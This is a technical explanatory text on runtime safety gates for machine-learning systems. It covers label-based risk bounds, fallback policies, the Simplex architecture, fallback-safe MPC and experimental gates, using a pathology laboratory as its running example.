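The laboratory can avoid modeling the shift by having pathologists label a random sample of the slides that the gate cleared. It can then use those labels to compute a risk bound, an upper limit on the error rate that holds with a stated probability. The sample must come from the cleared slides because the deferred slides, which pathologists already read, were deferred for looking risky, so their error rate doesn't directly measure the executed error.

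For n random labels with k errors, Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

which is at least as high as the true error rate with probability 1 − δ. A bound based on the binomial distribution is tighter. It is the highest error rate at which k errors or fewer would still occur with a probability of at least δ. The table compares the two for δ = 5 per cent, starting with a model much less accurate than the laboratory's.

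| Errors in the sample | Observed rate | Hoeffding bound | Binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 100 | 8% | 20.2% | 14.0% |
| 16 in 200 | 8% | 16.7% | 11.9% |
| 0 in 299 | 0% | 7.1% | just under 1% |

Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare errors because it allows for as much random variation as a model that is wrong half the time would show. Even if the model makes no errors, the inequality requires 14,979 labels to bound the error rate at 1 per cent. The binomial bound requires 299, because a model with a 1 per cent error rate has a probability of 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent, of making no errors on 299 random cases. Patel and Jung point out that no valid test can use fewer labels, and that a limit of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995.

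These are minimum numbers, and a good model can easily fail the test. At the laboratory's executed error of 0.25 per cent, the chance of finding no error in 299 slides is 47 per cent. If the laboratory plans for one permitted error, it needs 473 labels, and the chance of passing rises to 67 per cent.

Time is the greater obstacle, because at 20 random readings a week the laboratory needs 15 weeks to collect 299 labels. The bound then describes the average over those 15 weeks, so a scanner that arrived in the last week barely affects it. If the laboratory uses only the latest week's 20 labels, the bound is 13.9 per cent even when all 20 clearances were right. The laboratory can read more slides after a shift alarm, when old labels are least informative. At 100 readings a day, it would have 299 labels within three days.

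### Bounds that hold at all times

The bounds in the table are valid for a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose the laboratory reads 299 slides, finds one error, and continues to 473 in the hope of finding no more. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, the chance of passing at either 299 or 473 slides is 7.6 per cent, not 5, and it rises further with more checks.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed this with simulated data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They recomputed an ordinary 90 per cent bound at up to 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000. The probability that the bound had been wrong at least once soon exceeded the permitted 10 per cent.

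A simple remedy is to divide δ among the checks, giving the i-th check a share of 6δ/(π²i²). These shares add up to δ even if the checks never end. For the model with 8 errors in 100 labels and then 16 in 200, Hoeffding's bound rises from 20.2 to 21.2 per cent at the first check and from 16.7 to 19.0 per cent at the second. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead recommend confidence sequences, which are bounds designed to hold at every sample size at once. Some work like the betting test for repeated shift tests and adapt to how much the errors vary. In their experiments, these were tighter than ordinary bounds corrected for repeated checks. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends conformal thresholds to calibration data that keep growing, but under a shift it assumes that the weights are known.

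These bounds are the basis of the alarm test that Amoukou and colleagues later adapted to work without labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the original test on digits that they had blurred, moved or overlaid with a zigzag line, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of these changes, only moving the digits consistently raised an alarm. In a similar test with fog added to photos, only the heaviest fog did. Unlike the MMD test, this one uses the correct labels, so it can avoid raising an alarm over visible changes that do no harm.

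A high-stakes gate may need to require evidence that the model is doing well before letting it act. An alarm requires evidence that the model is doing badly, so without labels the model continues to act. Under the stricter rule, the model may act only while an upper bound on its current error stays below the limit, and without labels the fallback policy takes over. Gaus and colleagues similarly recommend returning to a conservative fallback when neither delayed labels nor a reliable substitute is available. The stricter rule sends more readings to the fallback, and at a limit of 1 per cent the laboratory's first 298 labels could not satisfy it even if the model had made no errors on them.

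### Late labels

Labels often arrive long after the action. The method by Podkopaev and Ramdas also accepts delayed batches, and its false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the test reacts later. At the cancer clinic, about six wrong clearances get through each week, so a four-week delay allows about 24 before the first relevant label arrives. A bound computed from those labels describes the model's performance four weeks earlier. Applying it to today's slides assumes that the error rate has not risen since then, and a shift alarm is a reason to doubt that.

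Late labels can also distort the estimate. A patient whose tumour the laboratory missed may come back within weeks, while a healthy patient may never return, so errors are overrepresented among the first labels. The bias can reverse if pathologists finish the easy slides first and leave the difficult ones for a second opinion.

The laboratory can wait until every slide in a random batch has a label, or it can count each missing label as an error. If 190 of 200 labels have arrived and four show errors, the second method computes the bound with 14 errors in 200. That bound is valid whatever the missing labels are, and it tightens as labels arrive that show no error.

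## The fallback policy and the switch to it

The gate's fifth step sends every deferred case to the fallback policy. The calculations so far assumed that a pathologist has time for each deferred slide and almost always reads it correctly. Good signals do not prevent harm if the fallback fails or takes over too late.

### What a fallback must satisfy

A fallback has to work from the state in which it takes over. A drone that responds to an alarm by landing needs a safe place to land within reach. The alarm must therefore come early enough to leave time for the manoeuvre. *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues) sets this condition for any detector of unfamiliar inputs.

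The fallback also must not depend on the component that failed. If the laboratory's scanner blurs its images, a pathologist who reads the scan on a screen sees the same blur and needs the glass slide and a microscope instead.

Engineers must validate the fallback under the shifted conditions in which it will run. Rain that obscures a car's camera also lengthens the car's braking distance, so a braking routine tested only on dry roads may fail when the gate switches to it.

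Eilers and colleagues trained an ensemble of agents to cross a 10 × 10 grid and then added an unfamiliar kind of obstacle. Each agent proposed a direction, and the monitor raised an alarm if the proposals were too evenly split. The average probability of hitting the obstacle was 4.2 per cent without a monitor and 0.39 per cent with one. Agents also disagree where two routes are equally good, so the researchers subtracted the disagreement that a familiar obstacle causes in the same place. This reduced the average probability of a collision to 0.25 per cent, with false alarms in about 11 per cent of cases.

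These results assume that the agent always avoids the obstacle after an alarm. If the fallback failed one time in ten, the probability of a collision would rise from 0.25 to about 0.64 per cent, and most collisions would result from fallback failures.

### Four kinds of fallback

An aircraft taxiing on a runway can safely brake and stand still as its fallback, but stopping is dangerous for a drone above a busy road or a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

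A simple controller keeps the system moving cautiously, but it can't recover from every state. In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle that cannot stop. Its backup controller slows the vehicle and circles it away from the nearest obstacle. In some runs, the vehicle hit the obstacle because it was already too close when the backup controller took over.

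A human can handle situations that nobody planned for, given enough time. If a car hands over control two seconds before a collision and the driver needs five seconds to understand the situation, the handover comes too late to prevent the crash. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* criticises earlier work for assuming that a handover to a human is always safe.

Abstention, where the system gives no output, works if the recipient treats a missing answer as a warning. In the experiment by Patel and Jung described earlier, the gate removed uncertain car detections before passing the rest to the vehicle's planner. A planner that treats a missing detection as an empty road could then steer the vehicle into a car that the network had correctly detected.

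### The Simplex architecture

The practice of pairing a capable but unproven controller with a simple, trusted one is older than deep learning. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) described it as the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw's dissertation on the subject (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

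Simplex consists of a high-performance controller, a safe controller and a decision module that chooses between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints. An admissible state is recoverable if the safe controller can take over there and keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A car driving at full speed one metre from a wall is in an admissible state, since it has not hit anything, but not in a recoverable one.

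The decision module has to switch to the fallback policy while the state is still recoverable. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. Braking from 11 metres away would still work. But if the module checks only every 0.1 seconds, the learned controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² until the next check. The robot would then be about 10 metres from the wall and need 10.6 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch at any check where the distance is below about 11.6 metres.

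The safe controller can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

The harder task is finding out which states are recoverable, which *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies as a constraint on any safe switching rule. If engineers overestimate the recoverable region, the switch comes too late, and if they underestimate it, the safe controller takes over unnecessarily. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that, for simple systems, classical stability analysis gives an estimate that always lies inside the true region. They used this analysis to control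 an inverted pendulum. For a wheeled rover, whose possible dangers are harder to put into equations, they used a safety envelope, which can limit speed and set a minimum distance to obstacles.

Nesti and colleagues also isolated the safe controller from the neural network, though both run on the same chip. The network runs under Linux in one protected area, while the safe controller, the monitor and the connections to sensors and motors are in another. A crash or cyberattack in the first area should not affect the second. The monitor can also switch to the safe controller if the network's output arrives late, which matters because the computing time of neural networks varies. A gate likewise needs to treat a missing score as an alarm.

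In both systems, the monitor tracks the physical state, such as the angle of the pendulum or the distance to an obstacle. This works whether or not the network is right, as long as other sensors measure that state reliably. If a neural network also provides the robot's position, the monitor may receive a wrong position and never switch. The gate's signals are useful then because they assess the network itself. Nesti and colleagues name uncertainty estimates and tests for unfamiliar inputs as possible additions but leave them to future work.

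### Planning the fallback before the alarm

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the robot's motion to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action, and then plans again. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone extend MPC in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* so that a working fallback plan exists before any alarm.

1. Engineers define a recovery set, which contains states where the robot can stay safe without its vision network. For a drone, these could be all the states in which it has landed away from the road.
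2. They set a limit on the vision error that counts as normal.
3. At every step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, whatever the wind and the vision error do within their limits.
4. Both plans begin with the same action, which the robot carries out.
5. If there is no alarm at the next step, the controller computes two new plans. If there is one, the robot follows the rest of the old fallback plan, using only measurements that don't depend on the vision network.
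6. Once in the recovery set, the robot follows a simple policy that keeps it there, such as leaving the motors off.

The normal and fallback plans share their first action because the alarm may come only after the robot has acted. If only the normal plan included that action, the rest of the fallback plan might no longer work from the robot's new position. The method guarantees safety if an alarm comes no later than the first vision error above the limit. A higher limit makes normal operation more cautious, because the plans must tolerate larger errors, while a lower one triggers the fallback more often.

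Sinha and colleagues tested the planning on a simulated drone with a perfect alarm. In one test, the drone's vision failed during landing. It abandoned the landing and flew up into open space, whereas a drone without a fallback plan crashed. In another, the drone had to cross a road. It kept a landing site on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only once it had found a plan to reach a site on the far side. A comparison drone began looking for a landing plan only after its vision failed, and it came down on the road.

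The researchers also calibrated a real alarm to limit how often it misses errors. They collected runs in which the vision error exceeded its limit and recorded the anomaly score at the first such moment in each run. Using one score per run avoids the dependence between successive images. With 99 such scores and a permitted miss rate of 5 per cent, the monitor raises an alarm when the current score reaches the fifth-lowest recorded score. The score for a new failure from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it falls below that threshold about 5 per cent of the time.

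The method can use any anomaly score, including ensemble disagreement. A poor score causes more false alarms but doesn't weaken the guarantee against misses. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, the method needs at least 20 recorded failures. With fewer, it would have to raise an alarm at every step.

The full system steered a simulated aircraft along a runway, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. Its vision network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the weather could turn bad during a run. Vision errors counted as normal up to 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 metres in position, and the aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. The researchers used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. With the total risk set at 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80 per cent of those that stopped would otherwise have failed. Even with the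 risk set at 5 per cent, the system almost never stopped an aircraft whose vision errors were still within the normal limits.

But the calibration and test runs had the same mix of weather. The guarantee weakens by the total variation distance between the distributions of failures in calibration and in use, and nobody can tightly bound that distance without further assumptions. The method therefore protects against kinds of shift that engineers have anticipated and sampled. It also has no rule for returning to normal operation, so after a false alarm the aircraft would stay on the runway until someone intervened.

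### Finding the last safe moment to switch

Fallback-safe MPC changes the robot's normal behaviour to keep the fallback available. The gatekeeper by Cherenson and colleagues leaves the normal policy as it is and calculates how long the robot can follow it before the backup policy must take over. It does the following at regular intervals:

1. List candidate switching times, for example each of the next 50 time steps.
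2. For each candidate, simulate many possible futures with random disturbances. In each one, the robot follows the normal policy until the candidate time and the backup policy after it.
3. Count the futures that come too close to an obstacle or fail to reach a state where the backup policy can keep the robot safe.
4. Compute an upper bound on the failure probability from this count, using the binomial distribution.
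5. Choose the latest candidate whose bound is below the permitted risk. If there is none, keep the switching time chosen earlier.

The bound has to allow for the search over candidates. With 1,000 simulated futures, 50 candidates and 90 per cent confidence, a candidate with no failures has a bound of about 0.6 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent if it were the only candidate.

The method is distributionally robust, meaning that it allows the real disturbances to differ from the simulated ones. Engineers choose a radius β, and the guarantee holds if shifting each simulated disturbance by at most β could produce the real distribution. The gatekeeper multiplies β by the greatest effect that a disturbance of size 1 can have on the safety margin, and it counts every future with a margin smaller than this product as a failure. For a simulated racing car, β was 0.25 and the greatest effect was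 2, so a future counted as safe only if the car stayed at least 0.5 metres from the edge of the track.

Cherenson and colleagues compared their method with four others on the vehicle that cannot stop, using 25 starting positions. Their method was safe in 96 per cent of runs, compared with 16 per cent for the original gatekeeper, which does not account for random disturbances. The best of the other methods was safe in 28 per cent, but the figures for it and one other method also count runs where the method found no solution as unsafe. Each decision took about 0.02 seconds.

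The other two systems were the racing car and a fighter jet flying low through a canyon. The table shows the share of 50 runs that stayed safe.

| System | Normal policy only | With gatekeeper | Time under backup policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, simple noise | 92% | 94% | 1.0% |
| Racing car, noise from recorded laps | 76% | 92% | 2.3% |
| Fighter jet | 40% | 88% | 13.9% |

With simple noise, the difference is one run in 50. The other gains are large, and the average speed fell by no more than 3 per cent. However, the researchers designed the backup policies for the car and the jet by hand. The car's policy slowed it to 6 metres per second near the centre of the track, and the jet's policy made it climb out of the canyon. The researchers did not verify these policies, so the method's guarantee for both systems covers only the simulated horizon, which was half a second for the car.

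The permitted risk also applies to a single decision, not to a whole run, and complete runs were less safe than it might suggest. In 100 trials per setting, at least 94 per cent of single decisions met the permitted risk, more than the required 90 per cent.

| Permitted risk per decision | Safe runs | Average time to goal | Time under backup policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | never reached | 100% |
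| 5% | 88% | 7.5 s | 22% |
| 10% | 80% | 7.4 s | 26% |
| 50% | 12% | 6.5 s | 32% |

The gatekeeper can postpone the switch again at each step, and each postponement carries the permitted risk. Cherenson and colleagues note that the uncertainty adds up over repeated decisions and that a guarantee for a whole run would require stricter limits at each step. But at a limit of 1 per cent, the vehicle already spent all its time under the backup policy and never reached its goal.

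The laboratory's shift test cannot provide a value for β, because the MMD does not measure how far individual disturbances have moved. Cherenson and colleagues suggest treating β as a tuning parameter if it is unknown. Their backup policy also requires the obstacles' locations, so unlike the fallback in the runway test, it offers no protection if the vision system fails completely.

### Several alarms in a row

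A monitor that ranks risky moments well can still switch to the fallback far too often. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested a monitor for OpenVLA, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In failed attempts with a partly covered image, the monitor distinguished the steps just before the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. This figure is probably too high because the training and test runs shared their starting positions.

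On undisturbed images, the same monitor issued 3.32 separate warnings per attempt, covering only 2.6 per cent of the time steps. Some may have been justified, since the robot failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed attempts in the main experiment. But a gate that acted on every warning would interrupt the robot about three times per attempt.

A persistence rule reduces such interruptions by requiring several alarms in a row. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the probability of three false alarms in a row is 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent. Requiring three alarms delays the switch by two steps if the test detects a real shift every time.

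Tests on overlapping windows are not independent. Suppose a robot tests its latest 200 images after every 20 new ones, so that neighbouring windows share 90 per cent of their images. If a false alarm then has an 80 per cent chance of recurring in the next window, the probability of three false alarms in a row is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2 per cent, which is 256 times the probability for independent tests.

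The delay is also much longer if the test often misses the shift. Let q be the probability that it detects the shift in any one window, independently of the others. The average number of windows until three consecutive alarms is (1 − q³)/((1 − q)q³). The table applies this formula to the earlier example of a new scanner, where four wrong clearances get through each day until the alarm.

| Detection per window | Windows until one alarm | Windows until three in a row | Errors until one alarm | Errors until three in a row |
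|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3 | 4.8 | 5 | 19 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 51 | 13 | 206 |

A persistence rule therefore suits a robot that tests many times a second, but not a laboratory that tests once a day. The laboratory could instead lower the disagreement threshold at the first alarm, then stop all clearances if there are further alarms or a check of cleared slides fails.

### Switching back and forth

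If the gate uses the same threshold for leaving the model and returning to it, it will switch constantly when the score fluctuates around that threshold. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. Suppose each switch can double a robot's deviation from its path, and the deviation then halves every second. If the gate switches every half second, the deviation grows by about 40 per cent with each switch, whereas if it switches every three seconds, the deviation shrinks each time to a quarter of its previous size.

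One remedy is hysteresis, or separate thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back. For example, the fallback could take over when disagreement exceeds 0.5 bits and hand back control only when it falls below 0.3 bits. A score that fluctuates between 0.4 and 0.6 bits would then cause one switch instead of dozens. Another remedy is a minimum dwell time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses one to make sure the safe controller has stabilised the system before the high-performance controller returns.

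*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes a third option, which is to blend the two controllers' outputs and gradually shift the weight from one to the other. This avoids sudden changes, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* points out that such designs are difficult to certify. Blending two safe actions can also produce an unsafe one, as in the earlier example of averaged steering angles.

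### When the fallback is a team of people

The number of slides that pathologists can read limits how many the gate can defer. In a larger laboratory, the model might propose to clear 400 slides a day, while the pathologists can read 80 deferred slides. On a normal day, the gate defers 5 per cent, or 20 slides. If a shift alarm stops all clearances, all 400 slides go to the pathologists, and the backlog grows by 320 slides a day, reaching 1,600 after five days. Once the alarm ends, the pathologists can read 60 extra slides a day, so they need 27 working days to catch up.

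If there is a false alarm on one day in 20, the average workload is 39 slides a day, less than half of what the team can read. But each false alarm still creates a backlog that takes more than five days to clear. If alarms occur on more than about 16 per cent of days, the backlog grows without limit.

Overworked readers may also make more mistakes. If a missed tumour is as bad as 200 readings and tired pathologists miss a tenth of the tumours they read, a slide is worth deferring when its probability of a tumour exceeds about 0.56 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for perfect readers. The threshold barely changes, but the pathologists still miss one in ten of the tumours that the gate defers to them.

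The best response is often to remove the cause. If a new scanner triggered the alarm, the laboratory can rescan the slides on the old one, and the model can resume with the kind of images it was trained on. The laboratory can also arrange in advance for another hospital to take part of the load. If neither is possible, the laboratory can lower the threshold so that the gate defers the 80 slides with the highest disagreement, and hold back the other 320 results. Pathologists can then read the urgent cases first. Holding results is also a form of abstention, and it harms patients whose treatment is delayed. Releasing them would mean accepting the model's errors during an alarm, so the laboratory should decide beforehand who may authorise it. Hodge and colleagues recommend planning the response to alerts when the model goes into service, including immediate actions, an assessment of the impact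 and steps to correct the problem.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people can effectively oversee the systems the Act classes as high-risk, which includes being able to override or stop them. Article 15 mentions backup or fail-safe plans as a way to make such systems robust. Neither article specifies how many cases a team must be able to handle. Amendments can change the requirements and the dates they take effect, so a laboratory should consult the current official text.

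### Restoring the model

The decision to restore the model should depend on labels, because the end of an alarm is weak evidence that the model is safe again. If the test detects a shift in 30 per cent of windows, the next window has a 70 per cent chance of raising no alarm while the shift continues, and five windows in a row have a 17 per cent chance of raising none. In other cases the alarm never ends because the laboratory keeps a new scanner, even though the model may handle it well.

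A laboratory can collect these labels while the fallback is in force by running the model and the gate in the background. In the original example, the gate would normally clear 160 slides a day. If pathologists read all of them, the laboratory has 320 relevant labels after two days, more than the 299 error-free ones it needs for a risk bound of 1 per cent. The larger laboratory can't read every slide. If it reads a random sample of 40 a day from the slides the gate would have cleared, it needs eight working days to reach 299.

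Such evidence is harder to collect for a robot because the fallback changes what the robot experiences. An aircraft stopped on a runway keeps seeing the same stretch, so its images are little help in judging how well the vision network would steer it further along. The gatekeeper returns to the normal policy as soon as it finds a new switching time with an acceptable risk. This is reasonable if the danger came from the robot's position, such as an obstacle it has since passed. If the learned component itself has become unreliable, the same simulations may rely on its wrong outputs, so engineers need separate evidence, such as supervised test runs under the new conditions.

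## Complete gates in experiments

A gate can fail even if each of its parts works well. The threshold may allow too much disagreement, or the alarm may come too late for the fallback to help. These faults appear only when a signal actually triggers a switch from a learned policy to the fallback and someone measures the outcomes.

Several research groups have built gates of this kind. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compares three signals for deciding when to replace a learned policy in a video player. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) describes a simulated car that gives way when ten networks disagree too much. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes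 a system that switches between a fast and a cautious driving policy.

The other three studies are from 2026. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues) uses the MMD and other signals to supervise image classifiers. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang) presents a gate for the controller of a power network, and *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu) presents one for a robot arm that learns by trial and error.

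Unlike the laboratory's gate, none of these six gates combines a deep ensemble with the MMD to decide when to use a fallback. The table shows how each one differs.

| Task | What triggers the fallback | Fallback | Missing from the laboratory's design | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video streaming | Ensemble disagreement or a novelty detector, one at a time | Simple buffer rule | MMD, and any combination of signals | Emulated network |
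| Road intersection | Disagreement of ten networks | Giving way with hard braking | Window test | Simulation |
| Highway driving, walking robot | A forecast plus a margin for its recent errors | Cautious policy or slower walking | Ensemble and MMD | Simulation and real robot |
| Image classification | Error bound from labels, with MMD and other monitors behind it | Handing cases to people | Ensemble | Image collections replayed as a stream |
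| Power network | Disagreement of several value estimates | Controller based on optimisation | Window test | Simulation |
| Robot arm | Predicted risk or uncertainty of one network | Recovery policy | Ensemble and window test | Simulation and real robot |

The power-network paper appeared in September 2026 and the robot-arm paper in October, so other researchers have had little time to repeat either experiment.

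### Three signals with the same fallback

A video service cuts each video into chunks of about four seconds and stores every chunk at several qualities. The player chooses a quality for the next chunk on the basis of recent download speeds. If it aims too high, playback stops until the chunk arrives. If it aims too low, the picture is worse than it needs to be. Rotman and colleagues scored each viewing by the formula

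ΣR_n − μ ΣT_n − Σ|R_{n+1} − R_n|,

where R_n is the data rate of chunk n, T_n is the time that playback stops to wait for it, and μ is the weight given to waiting. For example, if μ is 4, rates of 1, 3 and 3 with a wait of one second give 7 − 4 − 2 = 1. A steady rate of 2 without any waiting gives 6.

The learned policy, Pensieve, is a neural network trained by trial and error to choose video quality. The fallback is a simple rule that chooses the quality based on how much video the player has already downloaded. Rotman and colleagues used six collections of download speeds: one from a 3G network in Norway, one from a 4G network in Belgium, and four generated from random distributions. They trained Pensieve separately on each collection and tested each version on all six, which gave six pairs where the training and test collections matched and 30 where they differed.

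In all the matched pairs, Pensieve beat the buffer rule. In the mismatched pairs it usually lost to the rule, and sometimes it did worse than choosing qualities at random. A gate therefore has an obvious job here, and the researchers tried three signals for it:

- A novelty detector, a one-class support vector machine, learns a boundary around most of the training data. Its input is the average and standard deviation of the ten latest download speeds, taken at each of the last 5 steps, or the last 30 for the artificial collections. The gate switches to the buffer rule after three inputs in a row fall outside the boundary.
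- A policy ensemble consists of five Pensieve networks with different random starts. Its score is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between their action probabilities and the average.
- A value ensemble consists of five networks that each estimate the future score of one and the same Pensieve policy. Its score is the sum of their distances from the average estimate.

A strict gate will always look safer than a lax one, so the researchers set both ensembles' thresholds to match the novelty detector's performance under normal conditions. In every matched pair, all three gates scored higher than the buffer rule but lower than Pensieve alone, because false alarms switched control to the weaker policy.

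Rotman and colleagues scored performance on the mismatched pairs on a scale where random choices score 0 and the buffer rule scores 1. All three gates had a better minimum, mean and median than Pensieve without a gate. The novelty detector had the best minimum and mean, and the value ensemble had the highest maximum. The policy ensemble's mean was below 0, worse than random choices, although its median was slightly higher than the other two gates'.

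A gate can have a mean that low if it usually works but occasionally allows a disastrous decision. If 29 pairs scored 1 and one scored −40, the median would be 1 and the mean −0.37. The minimum and the mean matter more than the median for a high-stakes gate, so the policy ensemble was clearly the worst of the three.

Rotman and colleagues suggest that the five policies had learned different strategies that were all good. Such policies disagree even on familiar connections, just as two good policies can pass the same obstacle on different sides. The threshold had to be set high enough that this normal disagreement did not cause constant false alarms, so much of the disagreement on unfamiliar connections also fell below it. The value ensemble avoids this problem because all five networks evaluate the same policy.

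The other two gates differ because they measure different things. The novelty detector switches away from Pensieve whenever download speeds are unfamiliar, even if Pensieve would have performed well. The value ensemble can keep using Pensieve on unfamiliar connections if its members' value estimates are similar. This scores higher than the novelty detector when those estimates are right and lower when they are all wrong.

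Two design choices may have weakened both ensembles. Before computing the disagreement, the gate discarded the two outputs furthest from the average. On the laboratory's slide C, where four networks give a tumour probability of 0.01 and one gives 0.96, this would remove the only network that detected the tumour, and the remaining three would agree perfectly. The gate also reacted to the variance of the disagreement over the last five steps, not to its level, and strong but constant disagreement has zero variance. Rotman and colleagues left other ways of setting thresholds to future work, so their ranking may not hold for the plain disagreement scores the laboratory would use.

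Harmless disagreement is also less of a concern for the laboratory, because a slide either contains a tumour or it doesn't, whereas several ways of choosing video quality can be equally good. The video result is therefore a stronger warning for robots and other systems that choose among many acceptable actions than for the laboratory.

The signals also differed greatly in computing time. Training the novelty detector took less than eight seconds. One Pensieve network took about eight hours to train and one value network about four, so training the networks one after another would take roughly 40 hours for the policy ensemble and 20 for the value ensemble. A decision took 0.5 milliseconds with the novelty detector, 3 with the policy ensemble and 4 with the value ensemble, all negligible for a player that makes a choice every few seconds.

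### Disagreement about what an action is worth

Hoel and colleagues also measured disagreement about values, but compared the possible actions with each other. In their simulation, a car approaches an intersection at 10 m/s while one to four other vehicles come from the sides. Four times a second, the policy chooses whether to take the right of way, give way, or follow one of the other vehicles. A quarter of the other vehicles stop at the intersection, and the rest keep driving regardless of what the car does.

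Ten networks estimate the value of each action. The reward is 1 for reaching the other side and −1 for a collision, with a small penalty for jerky driving. The networks have the randomised priors that Osband and colleagues proposed, so their estimates should disagree on situations outside the training data and on rare ones within it.

The gate works in three steps:

1. For each action, compute the standard deviation of the ten values and divide it by their average.
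2. Rule out every action for which this ratio exceeds 0.2, and choose the one with the highest average value among the rest.
3. If no action remains, give way, with braking of up to 10 m/s² instead of the usual 5 and no limit on how abruptly it starts.

If the ten values for an action average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the ratio is 0.05 and the action remains available. If the average is 0.1 with the same standard deviation, the ratio is 0.4 and the gate rules the action out. The score therefore mixes disagreement with the prospect of a bad outcome. That may help a gate, since both are reasons to be careful, but the experiment doesn't test disagreement alone.

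Hoel and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.2 after observing the ratio in test drives under normal conditions, where it averaged about 0.04 and stayed below 0.15 in 99 per cent of cases. Without the gate, the fully trained policy still had occasional collisions in 100 such drives. In one of them, the car braked too late, and the disagreement rose sharply beforehand, while the policy was choosing the wrong actions. With the gate, the car braked in time, and none of the 100 drives had a collision.

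Zero collisions in 100 drives is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3 per cent, by the binomial bound at 95 per cent confidence. That bound is too low, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same drives.

They then raised the other vehicles' speeds from the 8 to 12 m/s used in training to as much as 20 m/s. At 20 m/s, the networks without a gate predicted that the car could cross before an approaching vehicle that in fact reached the intersection first. With the gate, the disagreement exceeded the threshold for all actions as the car neared the last point at which it could stop, and the fallback prevented the crash. The gate prevented most collisions at these higher speeds, and it used the fallback in more drives as the other vehicles got faster.

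The fallback's strong braking contributes to this result. A car travelling at 10 m/s stops in 5 metres if it brakes at 10 m/s², half the distance it needs at 5 m/s². But 10 m/s² is about the most a car can achieve on a dry road, and no real car reaches it instantly.

Zhang's controller also learns by trial and error. It sets generators, batteries, capacitors and transformer taps in a local power network to keep electricity cheap and lines and voltages within their limits. It uses several value estimators, or critics, which come from an ensemble or from dropout sampling. Each critic predicts the full distribution of an action's future results, not just the average.

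This separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The spread within each critic's prediction, caused for instance by clouds over the solar panels, is aleatoric, and disagreement between the critics is epistemic. The controller loses control only when the epistemic part exceeds a threshold. The aleatoric part is the ordinary risk of running the network.

The epistemic part, like the laboratory's mutual information, stays low if all critics agree that an action is risky. Zhang handles known risks separately, by penalising during training any actions that overload lines or violate voltage limits.

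The fallback is an optimisation program that computes the settings from the equations of the power network. Unusual demand during a heatwave can cause errors in a neural network that wasn't trained on it, but the equations still hold. But Zhang's list of possible anomalies also includes ageing cables, whose electrical properties slowly change, and attackers who feed false meter readings into the system. If the optimisation program uses the cables' old properties or the same false readings, it may also choose unsafe settings.

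### A margin that follows recent errors

Disagreement and shift tests are substitutes for knowing the model's error. In some tasks the true outcome becomes known almost immediately, so a gate can use the errors themselves. Huang and colleagues did this on a simulated four-lane motorway with 50 other cars.

The gate chooses between two driving policies. In training, the fast one earned rewards for speed and for avoiding collisions, and the cautious one only for avoiding collisions. A separate network forecasts how close the nearest vehicle will be three steps later, as a danger score between 0 and 1. The gate adds a margin q to this score and switches to the cautious policy if the sum reaches a threshold.

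The margin comes from a conformal method for data that arrive in sequence. Let α be the share of forecasts that may err by more than the margin, here 10 per cent, and let err be 1 if the latest forecast did so and 0 otherwise. After each step, the gate updates the margin by

q_new = q_old + η(err − α),

where η sets how fast it changes. With η = 0.1, the margin grows by 0.09 after an error and shrinks by 0.01 after a success. It is therefore stable when one forecast in ten errs. If traffic becomes unfamiliar and the forecasts get worse, the margin widens until only about one in ten errs again.

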